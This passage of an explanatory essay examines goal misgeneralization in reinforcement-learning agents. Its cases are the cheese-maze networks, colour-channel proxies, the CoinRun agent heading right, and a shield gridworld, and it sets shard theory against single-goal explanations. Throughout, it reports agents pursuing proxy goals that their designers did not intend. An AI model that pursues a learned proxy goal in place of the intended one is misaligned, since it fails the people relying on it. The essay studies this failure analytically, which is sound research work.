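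The forecasts still give the explanation some support, because several people thought mixed behaviour likely from the training set-up alone. The explanation was therefore not simply made up afterwards to fit the data. A commenter on the post suggested that such forecasts would be more informative if people stated what they expect both if an assumption holds and if it doesn't. The proposed test of straight-line distance comes closest to this, because an agent that responds only to walking distance should ignore closeness in the image.

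### What the explanation rules out

If the weights can take any value in any maze, the model can fit any behavior. When the agent turns toward the cheese in a fraction p of its visits to some decision square, setting w_C − w_K = ln(p/(1 − p)) reproduces that fraction exactly, whatever it is. No behavior could prove such an explanation wrong, so we couldn't use it to predict what the agent will do in the next maze.

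Defenders of shard theory partly accept this. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions about people, they replied that the theory does not rule out large ranges of values or actions, and that the best way to attack it is to challenge its assumptions, such as that the brain learns by reinforcement. This may be hard to avoid for humans, because nobody has a record of every reward in a person's life, but we know which events earned reward for the maze network and can require the weights to follow from them.

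With that requirement, the explanation rules out some results. Cheese-seeking should not become stronger when the cheese moves away from both the agent and the corner while everything else stays the same. The agent should not be drawn to the bottom-left corner, since moves in that direction rarely led to reward. And a network that never earned reward for choosing cheese over the corner should not have a separate tendency toward cheese. Network 1, whose cheese was always on the corner square, fits this last prediction, but almost any theory in which training matters would predict the same.

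The difference between networks 5 and 15 is harder for shard theory to explain. Network 15 trained with cheese in a much larger region, so it earned reward for reaching cheese far from the corner. Its cheese-seeking should therefore depend less than network 5's on the distance between cheese and corner. Yet network 15 has the larger regression coefficient for this distance. This doesn't refute the theory, because the coefficients don't measure how often a network reaches the cheese. A better test would put cheese at the same positions for both networks and compare how often each one reaches it.

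A more distinctive prediction is that the tendencies are partly separate inside the network, so weakening one should leave the other largely intact. If every change that reduced cheese-seeking also ruined the agent's ability to reach the corner, that would count against the theory. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the tendencies are separate, so the team then altered the network's activations.

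### Several tendencies and planning

Proponents of shard theory argue that an agent with several tendencies can plan ahead rather than only react to what is in front of it. Such an agent can choose actions by their predicted consequences without maximising one objective that stays the same in every situation.

A small change to the model shows this. The agent now scores whole imagined routes instead of single moves, giving w_C to a route that ends at the cheese and w_K to one that ends at the corner. It can then avoid dead ends and find the shortest path to whichever target it chooses. In the far case it plans a route to the corner, because w_K is 2 and w_C is 1.2. If we put the same agent four steps from the same cheese, w_C rises to 2.4 and it plans a route to the cheese instead. The maze network may not plan like this, since the researchers think explicit search is awkward to build from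 convolutional layers.

An agent with a fixed scoring rule could make the same switch if it discounts later rewards, because the cheese is now a shorter walk away. But if moving the cheese closer in the image changed the agent's choice while both walks stayed the same length, a tendency that responds to visual closeness could explain the change. Discounting could not explain it, because discounting depends only on the number of steps.

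## Second reading: one goal that was not on the list

An agent with a single goal can also go to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, if the researchers did not test for that goal. The agent might value both targets and weigh each against the time needed to reach it. Or its goal might depend on a feature of the image that nobody had considered as a target.

### One rule that values both targets

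A fixed scoring rule assigns each outcome a value that stays the same in every situation. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, the corner is worth 1.5, and each step of delay multiplies a value by 0.95. A target worth v that is t steps away then scores v × 0.95ᵗ.

Where the agent goes depends on the distances, although its goal never changes. If the cheese is 5 steps away and the corner 20, the cheese scores 0.77 and the corner 0.54, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the corner is 10 steps away and the cheese 20, the corner scores 0.90 and the cheese 0.36, so the agent goes to the corner.

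With m steps to the cheese and n steps to the corner, the cheese wins if

0.95ᵐ > 1.5 × 0.95ⁿ, or n − m > ln 1.5 / ln(1/0.95) ≈ 7.9.

The agent therefore goes to the cheese whenever the corner is at least eight steps farther away. The stretch before the decision square adds the same number of steps to both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice.

A real policy is partly random. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random, with probabilities set by the difference between fixed scores:

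P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of cheese − score of corner))).

The number β determines how strictly the agent follows the scores. The table uses β = 10, an invented value like the others.

| Steps to cheese | Steps to corner | Score of cheese | Score of corner | Chance of choosing cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 91% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 70% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 5% |
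| 20 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.90 | under 1% |

In the first two rows, the corner is 15 steps farther away than the cheese, but the choice is more random when both targets are far away, because discounting shrinks the difference between their scores. One fixed rule can therefore produce choices that change gradually with distance and differ between runs of the same maze.

The example assumes that the agent gets either the cheese or the corner, which needs justification. If the agent received the corner's 1.5 only once, on arrival, it should walk back for the cheese, because any positive score is better than nothing. But the maze network often missed the cheese altogether. The rule can account for this if each step spent at the corner adds to the score. At 0.075 per step, staying there is worth 0.075/(1 − 0.95) = 1.5 in total. Leaving for a cheese that is one step away is worth only 0.95, so the agent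 stays.

### Where the rule and the maze network disagree

A discount of 0.95 is much steeper than the 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used in training, which lowers a score by only 1.5% over 15 steps. At 0.999, the corner would have to be worth 0.8% more than the cheese for the switch to come at a difference of about eight steps. It would be a strange coincidence if training had produced two values that close together. This doesn't refute the rule, because an agent can behave as if it had a steeper discount than its training algorithm. But the training set-up gives us no independent reason to expect 0.95.

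Mini and colleagues raise a different objection. An agent that discounts should ignore straight-line distance, so it should choose the cheese about equally often in two mazes with almost the same step distances but different straight-line distances. Their regression suggested that the maze network would choose it at different rates in two such mazes.

However, the effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not fully replicate, and one of the researchers later regretted making it a headline result.

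The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, the strongest predictor in the regression, is harder to dismiss. The discounting rule seems to predict the opposite effect. If the cheese is farther from the corner but the walk to it from the decision square stays the same, the walk to the corner will usually be longer. That should make the cheese more attractive, yet the network went for it less often. The network also accepted a long detour for a cheese near the corner but refused a shorter one for a cheese farther from it, which is the reverse of what we would expect if its values were fixed.

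A more complicated rule can account for this by making the cheese's value depend on where it is. Suppose the corner is still worth 1.5 but the cheese is worth 1.6 − 0.05q, where q is its straight-line distance from the corner. Take two mazes in which the cheese is 6 steps from the decision square and the corner is 12. If q is 8, the cheese is worth 1.2, which is 0.88 after discounting and more than the corner's 0.81. If q is 14, the cheese is worth 0.9, which is 0.66 after discounting and less than the corner's 0.81. The cheese doesn't move during a run, so its value stays fixed within each maze.

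Mini and colleagues accept that a simple but clever rule of this sort could predict the network's choices, though they doubt it would match the data in detail. They also think a value built from an odd mixture of distances would be easier to understand as the result of several tendencies.

This seems right for a rule with many such terms, but a single dependence on q is not especially odd. Every cheese that earned the network a reward was close to the corner. Training could plausibly produce the goal "get the kind of cheese that appeared in training", and a cheese in the bottom-left of the maze would fit that description poorly. The rule still has to specify how quickly the value falls with distance, and we can't determine that from the training history.

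### A preference for colour that came from one colour channel

The clearest example of an unlisted feature comes from a different maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The candidate goals were "go to the yellow object" and "go to the line". The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It appeared to follow colour more than shape.

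Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this result with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. To make that practical, they shrank the maze to 5 × 5 squares, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. They also redrew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.

The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking for bright squares in the red channel, the green channel or both, and all three methods earn the same reward. The table shows what is visible in each channel on a black background.

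| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green channel chooses a yellow gem over a red line because the red line does not show up in that channel. This looks like a preference for colour. If the line is green instead, the agent can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that such agents go to the line, as if they preferred shape. Neither candidate goal fits both tests, but "go to whatever is bright in the green channel, preferably a line" does.

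Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation in several ways. The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, and agents behaved differently with red lines than with green ones. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more similar. They then had these agents choose between a red line and a green line. Agents with a clear preference split about evenly between the two colours. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

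If the explanation is right, the agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also be the ones that prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated, with an R² of 0.56, so one accounts for 56% of the variation in the other. The researchers had expected a closer relationship. Each agent ran 1,000 test mazes, so chance would typically shift its measured preference by less than two percentage points. Most of the remaining variation must therefore have another source, such as differences in how strongly shape affects the agents' choices. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned both the shape and the green channel, with shape counting for more.

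Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the target. They expected these agents to agree with one another when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, but about half went for each object, and the researchers could not say why. The colour channel therefore explains only part of what these agents pursue.

The channel an agent relies on also depends on chance, which would explain why agents that differed only in their random seed split between the green line and the gem. An unlisted goal that explains one network's behavior may therefore not explain another's, even if their training differed only in the random seed.

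### Mixed results from indifference

An unlisted feature can also make an agent indifferent between the objects the experimenter is comparing. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three color channels. Two of them did not prefer a white line to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, which these two agents seem to ignore. An experimenter who had listed "go to the white line" and "go to the yellow line" as candidate goals would have recorded a mixed result. Their actual goal could simply be "go to a line that is bright in red and green", which both lines satisfy.

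The same could be true of the agents that showed no preference between a red line and a yellow gem. An agent that looks for anything bright in the red channel would treat the two alike and should usually take the nearer one. The published preferences are averages over all test mazes, so they don't show whether the agents usually took the nearer object. Sorting the runs by which object was nearer would be a simple way to find out.

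A goal that covers more objects than the experimenter intended might also explain some changes of target within a run. The keys-and-chests agent sometimes left chests unopened to pursue the key icons in its inventory display. The goal "reach anything that looks like a key" covers both these icons and the keys in the maze, so the agent may not have changed its goal when it turned toward the icons.

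### The wall at the end of the level

The CoinRun agent from the standard demonstration seemed to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. The end is both the farthest point to the right and the place where a wall stands, so heading there fits at least two goals. Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had by letting it pass through the wall. An agent whose goal is the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If the runs are independent, the true rate of this behavior is very likely above 97%.

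This counts strongly against the wall as the agent's goal and favours "move right". It doesn't show how sophisticated the goal is, because passing through a permeable wall takes no navigation. An agent that plans to get as far right as possible and one with a habit of pressing "right" would do the same thing at that point. "Move right" also doesn't explain why the moved coin still seemed to have some influence on the agent.

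The experiment also revealed a disagreement between two parts of the network, the actor and the critic. In PPO, the training method used, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimate helps determine whether an action turned out better than expected. The actor and critic have separate final layers but share the convolutional layers that process the image.

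Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also followed the estimates through a run with the permeable wall. The estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the agent moved on. The policy therefore behaves as if the goal were to move right, while the value estimate fits a goal of being next to the wall.

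This is consistent, because the agent does not use the critic when it acts. The area behind the wall was also new to the network, so the low estimates there may only reflect how the critic handles unfamiliar images. But the critic's estimates can still mislead anyone who uses them to look for an unlisted goal. If the researchers had inferred the goal from the critic, they would have wrongly predicted in every run that the agent would stay at the wall.

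### Some goal always fits

If we can add goals to the list after seeing the results, we can always find one that fits. Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has dealt with this problem from the beginning. Ng and Russell (2000) point out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem they call degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

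It is just as easy to construct a reward that fits one particular policy. Let π(s) be the action that the agent takes in situation s, and define

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns the maximum reward at every step by doing what it already does. For a policy that chooses at random, we can set R(s, a) = ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. A Boltzmann-rational agent that considers only the immediate reward, with β = 1, then takes each action with probability exp(ln π(a | s)) = π(a | s), which reproduces the policy.

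If the agent may also make mistakes, any goal can fit its behavior, so ruling out such rewards by insisting on a sensible goal would still leave every sensible goal possible. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

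For the maze network, this means "get the cheese" fits all of its behaviour if we assume it pursues cheese badly in just the right mazes. "Avoid the cheese" fits equally well if we assume the network is very bad at avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, at least if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that produces the policy contains the information needed to write the policy down, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some useless pairs come very close to this limit, needing only a few lines of code beyond a description of the policy. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that always produces π. Another combines a reward for doing what the agent already does with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.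 Simplicity also can't distinguish a pair from its mirror image, in which the agent has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given.

The argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived language can make any chosen pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones. They support this mainly with evidence about human biases, so it may not hold for a network that navigates mazes.

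More importantly, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so has nothing left to predict, which makes every pair that fits the policy equally accurate. Someone who runs a separating test has seen the agent in a few thousand mazes and wants to know what it will do in others. A reward defined as "whatever the agent does" can't be used to predict behavior in a maze where nobody has watched the agent, but "get the cheese if it is within eight steps" can.

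### What more environments can settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour doesn't determine the reward function. In representational unidentifiability, the reward functions differ only superficially. For example, multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best. In experimental unidentifiability, the reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments that the observer has seen. During the maze network's training, the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner were experimentally unidentifiable.

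More environments can remove the experimental kind. Amin and Singh give an algorithm for an observer who can watch the agent in any environment. It identifies a reward function over d states to within a precision ε, and the number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε). A 25 × 25 maze image has 625 squares, so with a precision of 0.01, the natural logarithm of d/ε is about 11. The algorithm needs some constant multiple of that number of environments, so a well-chosen series of tests can be short.

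Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show a related result for agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their actions random. We can resolve the ambiguity by observing their behaviour for the same reward in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. The maze networks were trained with a small bonus of this type, so the assumption is plausible. However, we cannot change the discount factor of a finished network, and training another network with a different one would produce a different policy, which might have a different goal.

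Both results assume that the agent pursues one reward in every environment and that we know its planner, meaning how it turns this reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without the second assumption, observing the agent in more environments may not help, because we can always explain the new observations by assuming a different planner. So anyone who proposes an unlisted goal also has to say how competently the agent pursues it, and keep that answer the same across tests.

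### What an unlisted goal has to predict

An unlisted goal explains a mixed result only if it predicts what the agent will do in cases that weren't used to find it. The colour-channel explanation partly meets this standard. An agent's choice between a red and a green line helps to predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem in a separate test. If the two choices had been unrelated, the explanation would have failed. The prediction from "move right" could also have been wrong, since the CoinRun agent could have stopped at the wall.

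Researchers could test the discounting rule on the maze network by editing mazes. The rule predicts that the choice between cheese and corner depends on the difference in length between the two walks. If the two targets are evenly matched, adding four steps to the walk to the corner should tip the choice toward the cheese, and then adding four steps to the walk to the cheese should restore the balance. Moving the cheese in the image while both walks stay the same length should not change the choice. If it does, the value of the cheese must depend on its position, and researchers would have to specify how before looking at further mazes.

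The number of adjustable quantities matters too. The simple discounting rule has three (the value of the corner relative to the cheese, the discount and β), while the regression on three distances has four. A discounting rule that predicted the outcomes in new mazes about as well would be a serious rival to the explanation with several tendencies. But if it needed a new term for every distance that turned out to matter, it would be the same formula as the regression.

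A single goal should also explain the runs that reach neither target. The maze network sometimes stops short of the corner. An agent that valued only the cheese and the corner square would have no reason to stop there, so under that description these runs have to be counted as errors. An unlisted goal that predicted where the agent stops would have a clear advantage.

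## Third reading: the test or the training produced the mixture

On the third reading, some agents seem to follow two goals because of a fault in the test or the training. An agent whose only goal is the cheese will sometimes miss it by mistake, and a test can make such mistakes look like a second goal. The agent's goal is then simpler than its results suggest. If training instead left the goal half learned, the mixture is real but would disappear with better training.

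### Slips that add up on a long route

Suppose an agent seeks only the cheese, takes the right step 97% of the time and never recovers from a wrong one. It completes a route of n steps with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% for 10 steps and 30% for 40. An experimenter who sorted the runs by distance would conclude that the agent goes for nearby cheese but often gives up on distant cheese, even though it has the same goal at every step.

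The maze researchers avoided this problem in their hand-edited mazes by measuring the probability of the first move toward the cheese at the decision square. In the example, this probability is 97% for a route of any length. To compare whole routes, Mini and colleagues use the geometric mean of the step probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which is also 97% at any length.

The geometric mean can be high even when an agent usually refuses one step, if the route has many other steps that are easy. The table compares the cheese-seeker with an invented agent that turns toward the cheese with probability 0.05 at the decision square but takes each of the remaining steps with probability 0.99.

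| Agent | Steps in route | First move toward cheese | Completes the route | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeker that slips | 10 | 97% | 74% | 0.97 |
| Cheese-seeker that slips | 40 | 97% | 30% | 0.97 |
| Agent that usually refuses | 10 | 5% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Agent that usually refuses | 40 | 5% | 3% | 0.92 |

Only the first move clearly separates the two agents at both distances. The geometric mean makes the agent that usually refuses look as if it pursues distant cheese almost as strongly as the cheese-seeker does.

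This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never recovers. In a maze, an agent that steps the wrong way can usually step back. If it moves forward with probability 0.97 and back with probability 0.03, it gains 0.94 squares per move on average and covers 40 squares in about 43 moves. Unless the time limit is very tight, it will nearly always arrive. Slips matter more in a game like CoinRun, where one mistake can kill the agent.

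Slips would also produce a different pattern from the one seen in the maze network. The agent starts at the bottom left, so cheese near the top right requires the longest walks and should be the hardest to reach. But the network almost always reached cheese in the top-right region where it had trained, and missed it more often elsewhere. The regression included the distance from the bottom-left of the grid to the cheese, a rough stand-in for the length of the whole walk. On its own, this distance predicted the outcome correctly in 71.3% of cases, no better than always guessing "cheese". The regression result is weaker evidence against slips than it seems, because cheese far from the start is also close to the corner, and the effect of a longer walk could be cancelled out by the effect of being near the corner.

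Slips could still explain part of the effect of step distance in the regression, which used the outcomes of whole runs. The researchers suspected that the action probabilities around the decision square would show the influence of straight-line distance more clearly, but collecting them for thousands of mazes was too much work. A regression on those probabilities would remove most of the problem. As another check, the regression could include the number of steps from the start to the decision square. An agent that only slips should fail as often per step on that stretch as on the rest of the route, whereas an agent that chooses between targets should not fail before the routes split.

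### Only one of the targets ends the run

In the maze test, the episode ends when the agent reaches the cheese, so it cannot visit the corner afterwards. But an agent that goes to the corner first can still turn round and collect the cheese, and the experimenter will then record "reached the cheese".

This can inflate the count for cheese. Suppose an agent turns toward the cheese on only 30% of its visits to the decision square, and otherwise walks toward the corner and comes back. The probability that it reaches the cheese within three visits is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Someone who saw only the outcomes would think it preferred the cheese. We do not know how often the maze network came back like this, but its 71.4% success rate does not directly measure how often it chose the cheese first.

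The asymmetry also makes the agent's behaviour at the corner hard to interpret. In training, network 1 always found the cheese at the corner, so the episode ended when it arrived. At test, it can stand on the corner square while the game continues, which never happened in training. If it stays, it may value the corner, or it may have learned nothing about what to do next. Network 5 could reach the corner in training without finding the cheese, but the cheese was rarely far away when it did. A fixed scoring rule can explain why an agent stays at the corner only if the corner is worth something at every step. Staying is weak evidence for such a value if the agent has no experience of leaving.

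Abdel Sadek and colleagues built one maze game of each kind. In Cheese in the Corner, only the cheese ends the episode early, as in the original maze, so a run counts as a success for both goals if the agent touches the corner and then finds the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, the second target is a dish, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either object, so no run can count for both.

The dish and the cheese also differ in how the agent's input shows them. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers marked the dish's position in six of them and the cheese's in only one, to encourage the agent to learn the dish as its goal. A fair test of preference would need targets that are equally easy to detect as well as equally final.

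Some of their test mazes are also impossible to solve, because each square has a 25% chance of becoming a wall and nothing guarantees a path to the cheese. A run in such a maze counts as a failure whichever goal the agent pursues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use agents trained only on levels where the two goals require different behavior to show how high a score is realistic. Comparing the other agents' raw scores with 100% would overstate how often they ignored the cheese.

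### Telling goal pursuit from incompetence

Langosco and colleagues use a calculation to separate goal pursuit from capability failure, and we can work out how it would treat an agent that switches. For a recorded path τ, the probability that a goal-directed agent would produce it is

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) × ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε.

The sum runs over possible goals R, such as "reach this square", and η(R) is the weight each goal gets before anyone sees the path. The agent picks a random move with probability ε and otherwise takes the best step toward its goal. Since ε is unknown, the integral averages over all its values from 0 to 1.

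A similar formula gives p_dev(τ), the probability that a "device", which reacts only to the square in front of it, would produce the path. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path comes from an agent is p_agt/(p_agt + p_dev).

Langosco and colleagues report each probability as a score, −ln p, so a lower score means a better fit. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. Paths that wandered from an unfamiliar start scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so the device fitted slightly better. The researchers generated these paths by fixed rules on a grid of 20 × 20 squares, so the result shows that the method can separate clear cases but does not measure a trained network. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

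An agent that picks one target per maze and walks straight to it will pass this test in every run, because each path fits some goal very well even though the goal differs between runs. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low test reward together with paths that, on average, fit an agent better than a device. A policy that switches targets between mazes easily meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on what counts as low reward, since the maze network still earned the reward in most of its test runs.

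Shah and colleagues set a stricter requirement for their examples, that the agent score close to the optimum on some non-trivial task in the new situation. An agent that switches between going to the cheese and going to the corner doesn't score that well on either task. It might on a combined goal, but then someone has to say what that goal is.

Agents that change targets within a run are harder to classify. Imagine a winding corridor with targets A and B at opposite ends, each 30 steps from the start. Assume these are the only possible goals, and that a device does no better than choosing each of the four moves with equal probability. Any 30-step path then scores 30 × ln 4 ≈ 41.6 as a device.

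| Path of 30 steps | Steps away from the best-fitting goal | Score as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to B | 0 | 3.8 | over 0.9999 |
| 10 steps toward A, then 20 toward B | 10 | 32.0 | 0.9999 |
| 15 steps toward A, then 15 back | 15 | 38.5 | 0.96 |

All three paths still look goal-directed, because even 50% correct steps is well above the 25% expected by chance. But the calculation fits the last two by assuming an agent with one goal and a very high error rate, which wrongly describes an agent that changed goals. The result is also less certain in a straight corridor, where the reaction "move left if the square ahead is empty" explains a walk to the left end as well as the goal of reaching that end does. The probability of an agent there falls to about two thirds even for the direct walk.

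The same method can test for consistency if we score all runs together. Suppose an agent makes ten runs of 30 steps in mazes where the routes part after 15 steps, and six runs end at the cheese and four at the corner. If its goal is the cheese throughout, it made 60 wrong steps out of 300, and the score is about 219. If it may have a different goal in each run, it made no wrong steps, and the score is about 12. Pure chance scores 416. Lower scores are better, so an agent with one goal and many slips explains the runs far better than a device does, and an agent that changes goals between runs explains them better still.

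This would rule out slips as the explanation for those ten runs, but it would not show whether the agent has several tendencies or one unlisted goal that favours different targets in different mazes.

### How much variety the training needs

Training can also leave an agent with a goal that is only partly right. By the end of training, Network 5 reached the cheese in practically every episode, so more training on the same mazes would have provided little training signal to change it. But the cheese was always near the corner, so training may have lacked the variety needed to teach the network to go to the cheese wherever it was.

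Langosco and colleagues tested this by enlarging the region where the cheese could appear during training. They measured how much reward each agent earned in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the agents still headed for the corner when doing so no longer always earned the reward.

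Network 5's mixed result lies between those of networks 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and that of network 15, which usually found it.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses the same maze with training regions of size 1 to 10. It describes the learned objective as reaching the upper-right position instead of the cheese. That is a fair summary for the smallest regions but too simple for network 5.

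Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels with randomly placed cheese from 0.001% to 10%, keeping the cheese in the corner in the rest. With ordinary training, agents continued to pursue the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%. The same was true in their version of the game with keys and chests, but in Cheese on a Dish about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, 2% made a large difference. No single threshold seems to apply to every game, so researchers have to test whether a training set is varied enough.

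Training for much longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish, the one game where Abdel Sadek and colleagues report trying it. Methods that train an agent on levels where its estimated regret is high helped more. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and what the agent earned, so an agent that ignores cheese away from the corner will get more levels with cheese in such places. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods produced agents that generalised well when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese placed at random.

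Choosing levels by regret can also fail. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable return was wrong. But when the method could edit levels freely, including by moving the cheese, it prevented the problem even when the original levels always had the cheese in the corner.

The most relevant result for mixed behaviour comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, kept the starting square fixed, and recorded how well each agent did. Agents with more varied training or a more advanced training method succeeded in a larger proportion of positions. Some agents had blind spots, where they failed despite succeeding elsewhere. The test used one maze and one trained copy per training method, so the exact positions may mean little. But the results show that a policy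 can learn to find the cheese in part of a maze before it learns to find it everywhere.

This supports the idea that network 5's mixture results from limited variety in training. The mixture is still real, because the finished network goes to the cheese in some mazes and not in others. Knowing what caused it doesn't tell us whether the network has several tendencies or one unusual goal, which we need to know to predict what it will do next. Supporters of shard theory would also expect rewards for cheese in many places to produce a more general tendency toward cheese, so their theory isn't undermined if more varied training removes the mixture.

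### Shields after the monsters are gone

The gridworld with apples, monsters and shields is a clearer case of a gap in training. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer test episodes, even after they had destroyed the monsters.

When Shah and colleagues instead trained agents on episodes of 100 steps, the problem disappeared, and the agents behaved almost identically to those trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random, which suggests they were no longer seeking shields.

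During the short training episodes, the agents earned points for eating some apples and never earned any for picking up a shield. But they didn't get enough experience of situations in which shields were useless. In the test, the agents created such situations themselves, because each collision between a monster and a shielded agent destroys both the monster and the shield. An experimenter who looked only at the first 25 steps of each test would have missed this.

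Another game from Shah and colleagues shows that the timing of a test can also matter. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It keeps learning in a world that never resets. At first it chops too few trees to do any harm. As it improves, it cuts down nearly all of them, and its reward collapses and stays low for a long time. Later it learns to chop only when there are seven or more trees.

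Researchers who tested this agent at its first peak in reward might have concluded that its goal was to chop trees as fast as possible. At the end of training, it appears to switch between chopping and sparing trees, but both behaviors serve the single goal of a steady supply. A mixed result can therefore be a temporary stage for one learner and the correct solution for another. Repeating the test at several points during training would help to distinguish these cases.

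### The dispute about a stronger learner

In 2023, a critic of the maze research argued online that the network was too weak for us to learn much from it about more capable agents. The critic expected that, as agents improved, "it seeks the cheese" would describe them more simply and accurately than a set of competing tendencies would. Turner replied that the network seemed very capable at its task, judging by its reward during training and videos of its behaviour.

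The critic proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model of the environment and an actor network. The actor chooses actions using the model's internal state, but does not search through possible futures while it plays. The critic predicted that DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, would learn the task faster and then find the cheese in more than 69% of test mazes, the figure then available for network 5.

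Both sides said how confident they were:

| Share of test mazes where DreamerV3 finds the cheese | The critic | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 69% | Expected | Would not be surprising |
| Above 90% | Even odds | Would be somewhat surprising |
| Above 99% | 20% | Would be very surprising |

Turner's and the critic's predictions differed less than their argument might lead a reader to think. Both thought a nearly perfect cheese-seeker unlikely, and a result of 80% would have been consistent with both views. If "somewhat surprising" means a probability of 15%, a result above 90% would favour the critic by a factor of 50/15, or about 3.3. A result of 90% or below would favour Turner by a factor of 85/50, or 1.7, so neither result would have come close to settling the question.

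The critic also suspected that the training task was too simple, and predicted that a slight change might produce a pure cheese-seeker. One suggestion was to place the cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner region, and the critic expected an agent trained this way to find the cheese in well over 69% of test mazes. Another was to always put the cheese on one of 25 fixed squares spread throughout the maze, which would keep the number of training positions the same as in a 5 × 5 region.

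Turner doubted that many slight changes would have this effect, and pointed out that even the agent trained with cheese in a 15 × 15 region, which covers every square in many of the mazes, sometimes goes to the top-right corner. But Turner agreed that 25 scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker. For the version with two corners, Turner tentatively expected an agent that goes far to the right whenever it does not go to the cheese, but was unsure whether it would have one tendency to go right or a separate one for each corner.

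The evidence from the 15 × 15 agent is weaker than it first appears. It rests on a few videos of runs in which the agent missed the cheese, and Turner remembered only that the agent probably went up and to the right. The critic guessed that this agent finds the cheese more than 95% of the time. If so, occasional slips could explain many of the failures. Some failures may also involve cheese outside the region where the agent trained, since the largest mazes are 25 × 25 squares. The most informative cases would be repeated failures in mazes of 15 × 15 squares or smaller, where the agent has a high probability of turning away from the cheese at the decision square.

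Nobody seems to have published the DreamerV3 experiment. The closest later work, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, used PPO, the same kind of algorithm that trained the original maze networks, so it cannot show what a different learner would do, but it does bear on the argument about variety. In Cheese in the Corner, randomizing the cheese's position in 1% of the levels was not enough to fix ordinary training, which supports Turner's doubts about slight changes, but about 10% was enough. The critic's 25 scattered squares would vary the cheese's position in every level, so that version would probably produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese, as both Turner and the critic thought likely.

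## What the inside of the maze network shows

Mini and colleagues changed numbers inside the maze network while it chose its moves, which let them test whether weakening one tendency leaves the other intact. They found parts of the network that represent the cheese's location and could make the agent ignore the cheese, but they learned much less about how the network steers toward the corner.

### Channels that follow the cheese

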